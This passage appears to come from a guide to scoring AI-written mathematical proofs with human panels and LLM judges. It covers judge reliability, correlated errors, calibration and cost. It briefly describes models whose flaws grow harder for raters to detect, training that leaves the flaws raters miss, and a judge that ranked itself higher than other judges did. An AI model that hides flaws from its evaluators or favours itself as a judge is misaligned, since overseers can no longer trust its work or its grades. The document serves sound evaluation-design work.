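A more serious problem is that the new model's flaws may be harder to see. If raters catch only 50 percent of them, they will flag 29 percent of its proofs, and the model will look slightly more rigorous than the old one. Planted flaws might not reveal this, because the flaws a researcher plants may be more obvious than the model's own. The developer therefore also has specialists examine 100 of the proofs the panel passed from each model. In this example, they would find level-2 gaps in about 21 of the new model's proofs and 9 of the old one's.

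Reliability also needs to be measured again for each new model. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) compared 32 models and found that evaluators tended to agree less about outputs from better models (the correlation between quality and agreement was −0.51).

### ProofAutoGrader

ProofAutoGrader shows how much more reliable average grades can be than individual ones. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, built it by giving Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, the proof to be graded, a reference solution and grading guidelines. Its average grades for 14 public models correlated with human experts' averages at 0.96 on 30 easier problems and 0.93 on 30 harder ones. Across 170 internal systems, the correlation on the harder problems was 0.87.

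On individual proofs, it sometimes missed high-level logical errors and sometimes graded unconventional but correct solutions too harshly. Luong and colleagues therefore recommend adding human checks when an individual proof's grade matters. *Hyperagents* (2026) found that it also tends toward extreme grades. Of the proofs people had labeled "almost" correct, it graded 98 as correct and 27 as incorrect.

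Even the high correlations don't show that it could answer our developer's question. The experts' average scores for the public models on the harder problems ranged from 3 to 66 percent, so a grader could rank those models roughly correctly without being very precise. It may still miss a small difference between two versions of the same model.

Results with other LLM judges also vary. *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of how well models follow instructions, reports that three judges ranked 14 models almost identically (rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98), although their kappa on single items was only 0.53 to 0.64. But in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five judges compared nine systems, and the rank correlation with human voters was 0.89 for two judges, 0.67 for two others and only 0.17 for the fifth, even after averaging over thousands of comparisons.

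### Where LLM judges can help

LLM judges can search every proof for suspicious steps and flag them for people to check, so that people don't have to read everything with equal care. They can also look up whether a cited theorem exists, or compare a model's claims with its log. People should still read a random sample of the proofs that the judges don't flag, to find out what the judges miss.

Adding more LLM judges helps less than one might expect. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges overlapped so much that the panel was worth only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a different panel of ten was worth 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. A unanimous verdict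 from LLM judges is therefore not a good reason to skip the human check.

A judge also needs to do more than match people's pass-or-fail verdicts most of the time. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) notes that a judge that failed every proof in its sample would have agreed with people 71.5 percent of the time. The developer should test judges on the reference samples, as with human candidates, and shouldn't use either of the two models being compared as judges. In *ComplexIF*, one judge ranked itself two places higher than the other judges did.

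Whenever a judge's provider releases a new version, the developer has both versions score the same reference samples and a set of real proofs that people have scored. The comparison should cover severity, hits and false alarms for each kind of flaw. The developer then adjusts the new version's scores to fit the human ones before using them. This adjustment removes only part of the error. In Sunkavalli's essay audit, adjusting the judges' scores with ten human-scored essays reduced their typical error from 191 to 167 points out of 1,000, and using 100 reduced it only to 160.

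The same version of the judge should score both models' proofs, even if that means scoring the old ones again. The developer should also rescore the reference samples on a schedule, since a provider may change a model without changing its name.

### What the panel costs

With one verdict per proof and some allowance for dropouts, the developer needs about 1,400 proofs from each model. If each of the three questions takes five minutes, rating all 2,800 proofs takes 700 hours. Repeats and reference samples add about 140 hours, and training the 12 raters for 15 hours each adds 180. The specialists need another 100 hours to examine 200 proofs for half an hour each. The total is about 1,120 hours, excluding the time needed to make the reference samples.

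That is expensive, but there is precedent: *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of how well LLM judges grade university-level proofs, used 48 experts and over 1,000 hours of human grading. Having 16 raters judge every proof would take 11,200 hours for the three questions alone, so a developer who needs reliable verdicts on individual proofs should use the large panel only for the few proofs that matter most.

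The size of the difference matters even more. If the developer only needs to detect a rise in flawed proofs from 20 to 40 percent, about 350 proofs from each model are enough, which cuts the main rating work to around 175 hours.

### Flaws that aren't on the list

A fixed list of questions can miss a new kind of flaw. Suppose a student asks for a proof that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n, and the new model instead proves the converse, that if n is divisible by 3, then so is n². All three answers are 0 because every step follows, no case is missing, and the output doesn't overstate what was proved.

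A rater who notices the switch describes it in the comment box, and someone who doesn't know which model wrote which proof reads the comments every month. The questions stay the same during a comparison, but if several raters report the same problem, the developer adds a question about it to the next version of the score sheet, with its own definition and reference samples. The panel also answers the new question for a sample of earlier proofs so that old and new results remain comparable.

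Comments help only if someone notices the flaw, and raters who have practiced looking for three flaws may be less likely to notice a fourth. The specialists who examine the passed proofs should therefore work without the score sheet and look for any flaw.

If the developer trains models on the scores, it should revise the list even more often, because training tends to leave the flaws that raters miss. It should also keep some questions and raters only for testing.
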